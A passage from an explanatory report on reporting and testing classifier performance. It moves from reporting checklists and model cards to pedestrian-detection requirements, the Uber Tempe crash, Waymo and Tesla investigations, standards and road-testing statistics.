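| Refused or unclear results | No separate item | Yes |
| Who labelled the data | If labels need judgement | Yes |
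| Whether the class mix matches use | As part of representativeness | Yes |

STARD-AI is closer to what the road report needs, mainly because it includes the confusion matrix and unclear results. TRIPOD+AI is stricter about subgroups. Neither has an item for recalculating precision at the prevalence expected in use, though a reader with the full matrix can do this.

*Metrics Reloaded* is a guide to choosing metrics and doesn't list which results to report. An international group of 73 experts agreed on a decision tree in which researchers answer questions about their task, such as whether the classes are balanced and whether some errors are worse than others. For classifiers, this usually leads to one score for all classes, scores for each class at the chosen threshold, and a measure such as AUROC that covers every threshold. Researchers can also check whether the predicted probabilities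 are accurate.

Model cards are short documents that developers publish alongside a model. Hugging Face, the largest site for sharing models, provides a template with fields for the test data, the metrics, the results and "factors", which are the conditions or groups to report separately. It also has a field for uses the model isn't meant for, but no separate field for a confusion matrix or confidence intervals, so a developer can fill in every evaluation field and still report only accuracy.

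A carmaker might start with *Assessment of machine learning classification performance* (2022), an ISO/IEC technical specification (TS 4213) that isn't limited to medicine. It covers leakage, confusion matrices, the three kinds of average and corrections for multiple comparisons. Its introduction warns that accuracy alone can be inappropriate and that macro averages are sometimes better. But its clause on reporting is less than a page long and much less detailed than the medical checklists.

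A draft international standard, ISO/IEC's *Performance measurement for AI classification, regression, clustering and recommendation tasks* (2026), is due to replace TS 4213 soon. It reached the registration stage on 29 May 2026. TRIPOD+AI has already replaced the 2015 TRIPOD checklist, which Collins and colleagues say researchers should no longer use.

### How well authors comply

Compliance is mediocre even with well-known checklists. *Adherence to the Checklist for Artificial Intelligence in Medical Imaging (CLAIM)* (2025) combined earlier reviews that had scored 421 studies against the 2020 checklist. The median study reported 68% of the items that applied to it, counting partly reported items as reported.

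The missing items are often the ones that class-wise reporting depends on. Each of these was missing from at least half of the studies it applied to: a measure of uncertainty, an account of which cases were included and excluded, and an analysis of the cases the model got wrong. Compliance was somewhat higher in studies published after the checklist came out, but showed no significant trend in the years that followed. Publishing a checklist may help a little, but it clearly isn't enough.

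Model cards vary even more. In *Model Hubs and Beyond*, Kadasi, Kondam and colleagues (2025) had annotators read the cards of the 500 most downloaded models on Hugging Face that classify text as positive, negative or neutral. About 74% gave no information about evaluation, and 96% gave none about bias, risks and limitations. In 23% of cases, the labels were so unclear that a user couldn't tell which output meant "positive".

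*AI Transparency Atlas* (2025) found better reporting in 100 cards for a wider range of models, with more than 90% of the cards including evaluation metrics. But those cards rarely described limitations or bias in any depth. *What's documented in AI?* (2024), a study of about 32,000 cards, found that developers often write disclaimers instead. Among the 100 most popular cards, 89% of the completed limitations sections contained a disclaimer, while only about 30% discussed limitations of the data and 27% limitations of the model.

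Kadasi and colleagues also tested the models whose cards gave a macro F1 score. About 88% of them scored lower on standard datasets from similar domains than their cards reported. Almost none of the cards identified the evaluation data, so the new test may have been harder, and the paper goes too far in describing the lower scores as developers overstating performance. These results are better evidence that a score is of little use to anyone else without a description of its test data.

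### Is a longer report worth the trouble?

A headline number is reasonable because buyers have to choose one product and leaderboards have to be sorted by something, but that doesn't justify leaving out the class-wise results. A buyer could first rule out any model that fails a minimum requirement for a critical class, then rank the others by expected cost. For example, if the lower end of the interval for pedestrian recall had to be at least 60%, the buyer would rule out the original model, at 48%, and keep the cautious one, at 69%.

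Ranking models by an average alone can be risky. In MIT EECS's *Why it's critical to move beyond overly aggregated machine-learning metrics*, Marzyeh Ghassemi, who worked on the search for hidden failures described earlier, says that the best model on average could be the worst for 6% to 75% of the data in a new setting. The researchers looked for such cases, so the range doesn't indicate how often a buyer would encounter the problem.

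Another complaint is that nobody reads long tables, so a report can start with a short summary and put the details later. Reinke and colleagues concede that the original *Metrics Reloaded* papers are very long and hard to read, and they have released an online tool with shortcuts for 21 common tasks. Collins and colleagues let authors put details in a supplement, and their shorter checklist for abstracts has 13 items, including performance with confidence intervals. A carmaker could put the plain sentence, the expected cost and the pedestrian row on the first page and everything else after it.

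Some users seem to value documentation. Kadasi and colleagues found a correlation of 0.62 between how complete a model's card was and its download ranking. This may be partly because developers put more work into documenting models that are already popular.

The strongest complaint is that a team that checks enough slices will find one that looks bad by chance, and may waste months on a problem that doesn't exist. In the road report, the 25-point gap in recall between day and night could be chance, since a gap at least that large would turn up about one time in ten even if recall were really the same. The 50-point gap between large and small pedestrians almost certainly isn't chance. If recall were the same for both, a gap that large would turn up less than once in 10,000 times, so it would still be statistically significant after correcting for testing 20 slices.

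The team should therefore choose a few slices before the test, based on what is likely to matter on the road, and label any others as exploratory, as STARD-AI requires. It also shouldn't conclude that there is no problem just because a gap could be due to chance. Recall at night could be anywhere from 19% to 66%, and the only way to narrow that range is to film more people in the dark.

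## What should be shown before a safety-relevant perception model is trusted?

Even a thorough class-wise report only describes how the road classifier does on single images. But a person appears in many frames as the car approaches. Whether the car stops in time depends on how the misses are distributed across those frames, how early the classifier detects the person, and how the rest of the car responds.

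### From missed frames to missed people

Suppose a pedestrian is in view for 10 frames, and the classifier's recall is 60% on each. If the misses are independent, the chance of missing the person in all 10 frames is 0.4¹⁰, or about 1 in 9,500, so the classifier finds 99.99% of people at least once. If it finds each person in either every frame or none, it finds only 60% of people. If recall varies from person to person according to a beta distribution, with a correlation of 0.5 between frames, it finds about 89%. A test on single images gives a recall of 60% in all three cases.

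One detection is rarely enough to act on. At 10 frames a second, the classifier's rate of one false alert per 660 images without a pedestrian comes to about 55 an hour, and drivers would not accept an emergency stop for each one. Braking software can wait until the classifier has detected a pedestrian in several consecutive frames. If it requires three and false alerts are independent, they cause one needless stop in about 8,000 hours. The true rate would be much higher, because a bollard that looks like a person in one frame usually looks like one in the next. The rule also makes the software miss more pedestrians, since the classifier detects only 70% of them three frames in a row, even if misses are independent.

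Three invented detectors show how little the per-frame figure settles:

| Detector | Result over 10 frames | Recall per frame | People found three frames in a row |
|---|---|---:|---:|
| A | Misses everyone in the first 4 frames, finds everyone in the last 6 | 60% | 100% |
| B | Finds 6 in 10 people in every frame and the rest in none | 60% | 60% |
| C | Finds everyone in 6 frames, but never more than 2 in a row | 60% | 0% |

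Detector A is the best of the three only if its six good frames come early enough. The distance a car needs to stop is:

Stopping distance = v × t + v² / (2a)

Here v is the speed, t the delay before the brakes take effect and a the deceleration. At 50 km/h, with a delay of half a second and a deceleration of 7 m/s², the car needs about 21 metres to stop. If a person comes into view at 35 metres, the model therefore has about 10 frames in which a detection would still let the car stop in time. At 70 km/h the car needs about 37 metres, so it can't stop in time even if the model detects the person in the first frame. Late braking still reduces the impact speed. If the brakes take effect 10 metres before the person at 50 km/h, the car hits them at about 26 km/h.

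Sometimes a perception model has very few frames in which to detect a person. In January 2026, a driverless Waymo taxi struck a child near a school in Santa Monica, California. The child had run out from behind a double-parked SUV and had minor injuries, according to NHTSA (2026), the US road-safety regulator. Recall is little help in judging such a case. The car's speed as it passed a row of parked vehicles outside a school probably matters more.

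Other image errors make no difference to the task. A car can ignore a person behind a fence 80 metres away, and it may not matter whether it labels someone a pedestrian or a cyclist if it brakes for both. A correct detection isn't always enough, either. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026) describes Waymo cars that detected a possibly impassable flooded lane on a fast road and slowed for it, but didn't always stop.

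An encounter, in which one person comes into the car's path once, is a more useful unit for scoring a detector than an image. The detector succeeds if it steadily detects the person before the last moment when the car can still brake in time.

### The Tempe crash

On the evening of 18 March 2018, an Uber test car killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The car was a Volvo with Uber's own driving system, which used cameras, radar and lidar (a laser scanner), and an employee sat behind the wheel to supervise. *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), the crash report by the US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), reconstructs how the software classified the woman.

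| Seconds before impact | Classified as | Predicted path |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | Not in the car's path |
| 5.2 | Other | Standing still |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Standing still |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Along the next lane |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Vehicle and other, alternating | Standing still or along the next lane |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Standing still |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Along the next lane |
| 1.5 | Other | Standing still, partly in the car's lane |
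| 1.2 | Bicycle | In the car's lane |

The sensors picked her up about 110 metres away, and the system tracked her until the crash. It did well at detecting an object but never classified her as a pedestrian, so its recall for pedestrians was zero. Neither result is enough to explain why the car didn't brake. Each time the label changed, the software discarded the record of where she had been, so it couldn't detect that she was walking steadily across the road. Its designers had also made no allowance for people crossing away from a crosswalk.

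The carmaker in the running example weighted mislabeling a pedestrian as "vehicle" at a hundredth of mislabeling one as "clear road", on the theory that the car would probably brake anyway. In Tempe, the car classified a pedestrian as a vehicle or a bicycle for much of the approach and kept driving. Whether confusing two classes is harmless depends on the software that receives the label, so someone has to test the classifier and that software together.

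The system detected an emergency only 1.2 seconds before impact, then held off braking for one second. Uber had added this delay because it worried that false alarms would cause violent, needless manoeuvres. After the delay, the system would brake hard only if that would prevent the collision altogether. Otherwise, it would sound an alarm and begin to slow gently. The car hit her at 39 mph. Braking at 7 m/s² from the moment of detection would have cut the impact speed to about 18 mph, by a rough calculation that ignores the time brakes take to build up force.

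Two other safeguards, the supervisor and Volvo's emergency braking, could have helped. The supervisor had spent 34% of the driving time on public roads looking down towards the centre console, where she had put her phone, and the NTSB named her failure to watch the road as the probable cause. It also blamed Uber's poor safety culture. Volvo's braking system switched off whenever Uber's system was active, partly because the two radars used the same frequencies. Volvo later simulated 20 variations of the woman's movement, and its system avoided her in 17 and slowed the car to below 10 mph in the other three. Volvo ran the simulation itself and assumed perfect sensors, so the true number of avoided collisions could be lower.

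Uber's cars had already driven this 11-mile route about 50,000 times. Even if nobody had died on any of those trips, they could only have shown, with 95% confidence, that the system killed fewer than about one person per 190,000 miles, whereas American drivers kill about one per 92 million miles.

### Tesla's cameras in glare and dust

Tesla's "Full Self-Driving (Supervised)" relies on cameras alone and requires the driver to stay alert. In 2021 Tesla began dropping radar and added software meant to detect when the cameras' view was impaired. NHTSA's *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2026) lists nine crashes, one of them fatal, in conditions such as glare and airborne dust. In the crashes NHTSA reviewed, the software either failed to detect the impairment or gave no alert until immediately before the crash. In some, the system also lost track of a vehicle ahead or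 never detected it.

Nine crashes among an estimated 2.4 million cars don't give a failure rate, because nobody has published how far the cars drove in glare. NHTSA believes crashes may have been under-reported, because Tesla described limits in its data and labelling that kept it from identifying all crashes uniformly. Tesla found that an updated version of the warning software might have made a difference in three of the nine.

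NHTSA has not ruled that the cars are defective. It moved the case to a more detailed stage in March 2026 and was still requesting data that July (*Information Request ID EA26002-01*, 2026). The crashes do make a good case for testing whether a detector can tell when its own perception is failing, separately from testing its recall. A driver warned five seconds ahead that the car can't see can still act.

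### Setting the requirement

Suppose the carmaker wants to use a much-improved version of the road classifier for emergency braking, with the driver still responsible. The carmaker first states the operational design domain, the conditions in which the system is meant to work. In this case, the domain is city streets at up to 50 km/h, by day or under street lights, dry or in rain, with one model of camera. Snow and fog are outside the domain, so the system must detect them and warn the driver.

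The domain has to cover what people do as well as where the car goes. Uber had limited its tests by route, speed and weather, but the domain still included people who cross mid-block. Lists of object classes have similar gaps. According to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E-034* (2025), Waymo recalled software after its cars had hit chains, gates and similar barriers a total of 16 times. The causes lay in how the cars detected the barriers or reacted to them.

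The next step is to list the hazards. The system might brake too late for a person, or not at all. It might brake hard when nothing is in the way, with another car close behind. Drivers might also start to rely on it.

The carmaker then picks the slices that must pass separately, and its guesses can be badly wrong. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, a research body funded by US insurers, drove three 2023 models towards a dummy at 25 mph, varying the dummy's clothing and the street lighting. Claims Journal's *IIHS* (2025) reports that the Honda hit the dummy in 84% of runs and the Mazda in 88%, while the Subaru hit it in only one run. More light sometimes made the results worse. When the dummy wore reflective strips on its limbs, much like a road worker's, the Honda and the Mazda didn't slow down at all. Few people would have thought to test the strips, because they exist to make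 people easier to see.

AASHTO Journal's *AAA* reports that the American Automobile Association found something similar in 2025. High-visibility clothing sometimes helped detection and sometimes prevented it completely. The tests also show that such systems can improve quickly, since cars avoided the dummy at night in 60% of runs, up from none in 2019.

The carmaker settles on six slices: adults by day, children by day, people under street lights, people in rain, people who are partly hidden, and people in reflective clothing. It writes down these requirements before testing begins:

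| Requirement | Where it is tested | Evidence needed for 95% confidence |
|---|---|---|
| Timely, steady detection in at least 99% of encounters, in every slice | Cities absent from the training data | 773 encounters per slice with at most 3 misses |
| At most one needless emergency stop per 100,000 km | Silent trial | 300,000 km with none, or about 474,000 km with one |

By the rule of three, 299 encounters without a miss would be enough for each slice. But even if the true miss rate were only 0.1%, the system would have just a 17% chance of passing all six slices. Allowing up to three misses in 773 encounters per slice raises that chance to about 95% and brings the total to 4,638 encounters. Because every slice has to pass, the carmaker doesn't need to correct for testing six of them.

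The choice of 99% suits this product only because the driver is the main safeguard. Suppose a company runs 1,000 driverless taxis, and 20 people a day cross in front of each one. That is 7.3 million encounters a year, and if the detector missed 1% of them, the cars would fail to brake in time 73,000 times. A driverless car needs a miss rate so low that no affordable test of one detector could demonstrate it.

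The limit on needless stops is strict too. At 36 km/h and 10 frames a second, a car records one frame per metre, so the requirement allows one needless stop in 100 million frames. The original classifier raises a false alert about once in 660 frames. Tracking, a check that the person is in the car's path, and perhaps a second sensor have to keep nearly all of these alerts from stopping the car.

### Testing at new sites and in silence

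Each of the 4,638 encounters should involve a different person, in a city that supplied no training data. With eight cities, each would contribute about 97 encounters per slice. If results within a city had a correlation of only 0.01, the encounters in a slice would provide about as much information as half that number of independent ones. Adding cities would help more than filming more in the same ones.

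Ordinary driving fills common slices quickly but may never fill rare ones. A car that meets 20 crossing pedestrians an hour would record 773 adults in daylight in a week's driving. If one person in 500 wears reflective strips, filling the last slice would take more than 19,000 hours. The carmaker would have to hire people to wear them, and should say so, because hired walkers on planned crossings will vary less than real road workers.

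The next step is a silent trial, in which the software runs on the road but can't operate the brakes. Twenty cars each covering 300 km a day would reach 300,000 km in 50 days. Reviewers check every moment when the system would have braked to count needless stops, and label a weighted random sample of the rest to estimate misses. Moments when the human driver braked hard are a good place to look for more misses. A silent trial can't show whether drivers will pay less attention once they know the system is there, or whether a following car would have hit them if the system had braked.

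### Releasing in stages, and when to stop

Suppose the carmaker first switches the system on in 1,000 cars, which together drive a million kilometres a month. At the permitted limit, they would make 10 needless stops a month. If the carmaker expects the true figure to be about one, it can decide in advance to switch the system off if the count reaches five in any month. A system at the limit would have a 97% chance of being switched off in its first month, compared with 0.4% for a system as good as expected. The carmaker should also halt the release if a car hits a pedestrian whom the sensors recorded, until engineers know why the car failed to stop.

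A stopping rule can shrink the operational design domain instead of shutting down the whole service. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026) gives an example. In April 2026, Waymo cars in Phoenix drove past ramp-closure signs into freeway construction zones six times. Waymo restricted freeway driving until it had made changes. On 18 May, seven of its cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between cones into lanes with active construction, because the software failed to recognise the zone or gave priority to avoiding other hazards.

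Waymo restricted freeway driving again, this time until it understood the causes, but its cars could still use other roads. It began installing new software on 16 June and began resuming freeway trips on 25 June. This seems sensible, although the earlier fix evidently hadn't covered the problem. Deciding when to restart needs as much thought as deciding when to stop, and having changed something is a weak reason to restart.

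### Retesting after every change

A software update can break a behavior that its developers didn't intend to change. In NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), Waymo explains why its cars began to drive past stopped school buses. A long-standing feature moves the cars out of the way of buses and other priority vehicles. In August 2025, Waymo changed how the software predicts what other road users will do. After that, the software sometimes treated a car that had correctly stopped for a school bus as blocking it, and the car drove on while children could still be crossing, though no collision resulted.

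Waymo's monitoring caught the first known case on 22 September, and all affected cars had a fix by 17 November. According to Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* (2025), Waymo believed its cars were now better than human drivers around school buses. But the school district in Austin, Texas, reported five more incidents that November. A year later, NHTSA opened an inquiry into whether the fix had worked, because most of the reported incidents had happened after it.

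That comparison is weaker than it looks because the faulty software was in wide use for about two months before the fix, and nearly a year has passed since. The number of cars may also have changed, and people report a problem more once they have heard of it. To judge the fix, NHTSA would need to know how many stopped school buses Waymo cars met before and after it.

At least one later incident had a different cause. According to the preliminary account in NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), a Waymo car in Austin stopped for a school bus one morning in January 2026 and sent a query to a remote worker in Michigan about whether the bus's signals were on. The worker wrongly answered no, and the car drove past. Testing the perception model alone would not have revealed this problem, just as testing Uber's software would not have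 revealed that a supervisor was using a phone.

The carmaker can run every new version of the pedestrian system on all 4,638 recorded encounters and on each failure found since release. This takes little effort and catches many accidental changes. But developers who keep fixing the failures it reveals are tuning on the test set, so they need some encounters they haven't used before to support a new claim of 99%. If the camera changes, the carmaker has to make an entirely new set of recordings.

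### What standards and laws require

Several standards and laws already call for evidence of this kind. None of the five below specifies what share of pedestrians a detector must find.

| Document | Status | What it asks for on performance |
|---|---|---|
| ISO 21448 | International standard, 2022 | Acceptance criteria for the remaining risk, and test targets derived from them |
| ISO/PAS 8800 | Publicly available specification, December 2024 | Safety requirements for AI components and their data, tests against them, and checks in use |
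| UL 4600 | US standard for autonomous products, third edition 2023 | A safety case, independent assessment and indicators to monitor in use |
| EU AI Act, Article 15 | Law, with high-risk duties phased in | An appropriate and consistent level of accuracy, declared in the instructions |
| FDA guidance on AI medical devices | Non-binding; draft of January 2025 on the whole life cycle | Tests on independent data, with uncertainty and results for subgroups |

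ISO 21448 fits the Tempe crash well. It covers hazards that arise when nothing has broken but the design isn't good enough for the situation, and Uber's system reported no sensor or system failures on that trip. The standard sorts scenarios by whether they are known and whether they are hazardous. Developers must make the known hazards acceptably rare and search for unknown ones. They choose the acceptance criterion themselves and must justify it.

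ISO/PAS 8800 takes a similar approach to machine learning in road vehicles, including how data is chosen and labelled. UL 4600 centres on the safety case, a structured argument that links a claim such as "the car brakes for pedestrians in its domain" to the evidence for it. UL 4600 doesn't set a pass mark for performance, so two companies could both follow it and accept quite different risks.

Article 15 of the AI Act doesn't bind carmakers directly. The Act leaves cars to the EU's vehicle-approval laws, and the Commission must take the Act's requirements into account when it adds to those laws. For high-risk systems that the Act does bind, such as medical devices, Article 9 also requires makers to test against metrics and thresholds they have defined beforehand. Under the Act as adopted in 2024, these duties were to start in August 2026 for most high-risk systems and in August 2027 for those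 in regulated products. In November 2025 the Commission proposed delaying these dates to December 2027 and August 2028 at the latest, so a maker should check the amended text before relying on any of them.

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates medical devices, also has final guidance on planned changes. A maker can get advance approval for a set of future updates if it states how it will test each one and what result each must reach. This is close to what the carmaker needs for its own updates.

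The EU's 2022 regulation on approving fully automated vehicles suggests one death per 10 million hours of operation as an indicative criterion, and lets manufacturers justify others. At 25 mph, that is one death per 250 million miles. The criterion applies to the whole vehicle. Converting it into a minimum recall for pedestrian detection requires knowing how often people step into the vehicle's path, how often another safeguard prevents a collision after a missed detection, and how often a collision is fatal.

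### Can road testing settle it?

*Driving to Safety* (Kalra and Paddock, 2016), a RAND report, gives the best-known calculation of how much driving would be enough. It uses the rule of three again, with miles in place of pedestrians. American drivers had 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. To show with 95% confidence that driverless cars do no worse, a fleet would have to drive 275 million miles without a death. A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at 25 mph would need about 12.5 years to do this. Measuring a similar death rate to within 20% would require observing 96 deaths over 8.8 billion miles, which would take the same fleet about 400 years.

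The required mileage depends on the confidence level and on what counts as a failure. At 50% confidence, which the car industry sometimes uses for components, about 64 million miles would be enough. Kalra and Paddock find that a few million miles could be enough for reported injuries, which are some 70 times as common as deaths, if the cars caused none.

The arithmetic is sound, but fleets have grown. Waymo's freeway recall covered 3,871 cars. At the same nonstop pace, that many cars would drive 275 million miles in about four months and 8.8 billion in ten years. But a larger fleet helps only after release, and the software changes while the miles accumulate. A record without deaths across a dozen versions is evidence about the latest one only if the updates made little difference to safety, but an update caused the school-bus fault.

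Young (2020), in *Automated Driving System Safety*, disputes the statistics behind the 275-million-mile estimate and similar ones from Mobileye and Volvo. He concludes that "only millions" of miles are typically needed, except in Sweden, where fatal crashes are so rare that it would take 1.9 billion. If "millions" includes hundreds of millions, his conclusion isn't far from the original estimate, but a few million miles can't be enough for deaths alone. An average fleet of human drivers would cover 10 million miles without a death 90% of the time, so driving that far without one is weak evidence that a system is safer than average.

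Another reply is that a developer already has reasons for confidence before the first public mile, and that driving adds to them. A researcher makes this point in *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, a message to a mailing list of safety engineers. In a simplified example, a carmaker is 90% sure that its driverless car is ten times safer than human drivers, and thinks that otherwise it is ten times as dangerous. After 30 million miles without a death, the carmaker can be 99.6% sure that the car is safer. But if the alternative is a car only twice as dangerous as human drivers, its confidence rises to just 94%. Miles without a death therefore rule out a very dangerous system much faster than a mediocre one. The researcher concedes that strong claims remain hard to prove.

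### Simulation, redundancy and safety arguments

Kalra and Paddock conclude that developers need other methods. Simulation is the obvious one, since a computer can simulate billions of miles between software releases. It works well for questions of timing and braking, such as whether the car, given a recorded detection, would have stopped if the person had walked faster. It's much weaker for testing perception, because the detector processes rendered images. In the mammogram study described earlier, tests on generated images usually predicted whether a new scanner would help or harm performance, but understated the losses. A simulator also includes only the situations someone put into it, and Uber's engineers might well have left out a woman pushing a bicycle across the road mid-block.

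Using two sensors can greatly reduce the testing needed to show a low miss rate, but only if their misses are independent. If a camera and a lidar each miss 1% of people and their misses are independent, both miss only 1 in 10,000. Testing each sensor alone takes 299 encounters without a miss, while testing the 1 in 10,000 rate directly takes almost 30,000. With a correlation of 0.1 between their misses, both would miss about 1 in 900. Darkness, rain and odd postures can easily cause that much correlation, so a developer who relies on the calculation should collect cases where one sensor missed a person and count how often the other detected them.

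The failure rate of a human backup also needs to be shown. Uber's supervisor and Waymo's remote worker were both meant to provide redundancy, but calculating either company's safety required knowing how often the person would fail as well as the software's error rate.

Structured safety arguments bring all this together and expose the assumptions. For the pedestrian system, one such assumption is that a steady detection leads to braking. These arguments can also make a weak case look strong. An argument for Uber's tests, for example, could easily have included the assumption that the operator would intervene. An argument deserves more trust when outsiders have tried to find flaws in it and when the company monitors each assumption in use and states what result would prove that assumption wrong.

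### Does waiting cost lives?

If a system is already safer than human drivers, every month of extra testing means more deaths in crashes it would have prevented. Kalra made this case with David Groves in a later RAND report. They estimated that releasing driverless cars when they are 10% safer than human drivers would save more lives over the decades than waiting until they are nearly perfect.

The argument is strongest for emergency braking, because the comparison is with the same driver in the same car without it. A pedestrian the system misses is no worse off than they would be without it, unless the driver had come to rely on it. Claims Journal cites a 27% reduction in pedestrian crashes from such systems, but Spivey and Watson (2024) report that they make no difference at night. A system that often fails in the dark can still be well worth having by day, provided it rarely brakes needlessly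 and nobody advertises it as working at night.

For driverless cars, the argument depends on whether they already beat human drivers. Waymo says its cars have twelve times fewer injury crashes involving pedestrians than human drivers do, according to Bloomberg Government's *Waymo Plans Software Recall to Address Bus Incidents* (2025). A difference that large is hard to explain by chance if the crash counts are reasonable, but the figure is the company's own and depends on which human drivers are used for comparison. It provides little evidence about deaths, and it doesn't apply to another company's cars, to a new city in winter, or to freeways if the miles came from city streets.

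An average can also improve while performance in one situation gets worse. Human drivers pass stopped school buses too. In the January incident in Austin, the Waymo car was the first vehicle to stop, and five others went past. But human drivers make that mistake individually, while a faulty update introduces it across a whole fleet on the same day. A fix can remove it almost as fast, which is a reason to pause the fleet quickly and restart it soon after the fix.

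Pausing one feature or one version does much less harm than holding back the technology, but people debating this often confuse the two. Waymo's second freeway restriction, for example, lasted about five weeks. Americans drive 275 million miles in less than an hour, so even a very small release can provide evidence that no test programme could gather beforehand. With human drivers, about three people would die over that distance. If the cars were twice as dangerous, about three more would die, which is serious but a tiny fraction of the deaths the same mistake would cause after a full release.

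The argument for speed therefore supports starting small once the encounters and the silent trial have ruled out a very bad system. It doesn't justify skipping those tests, which would take months for the pedestrian system. A company that hasn't filmed 4,638 people crossing the road has no good evidence that its system does better than anyone.
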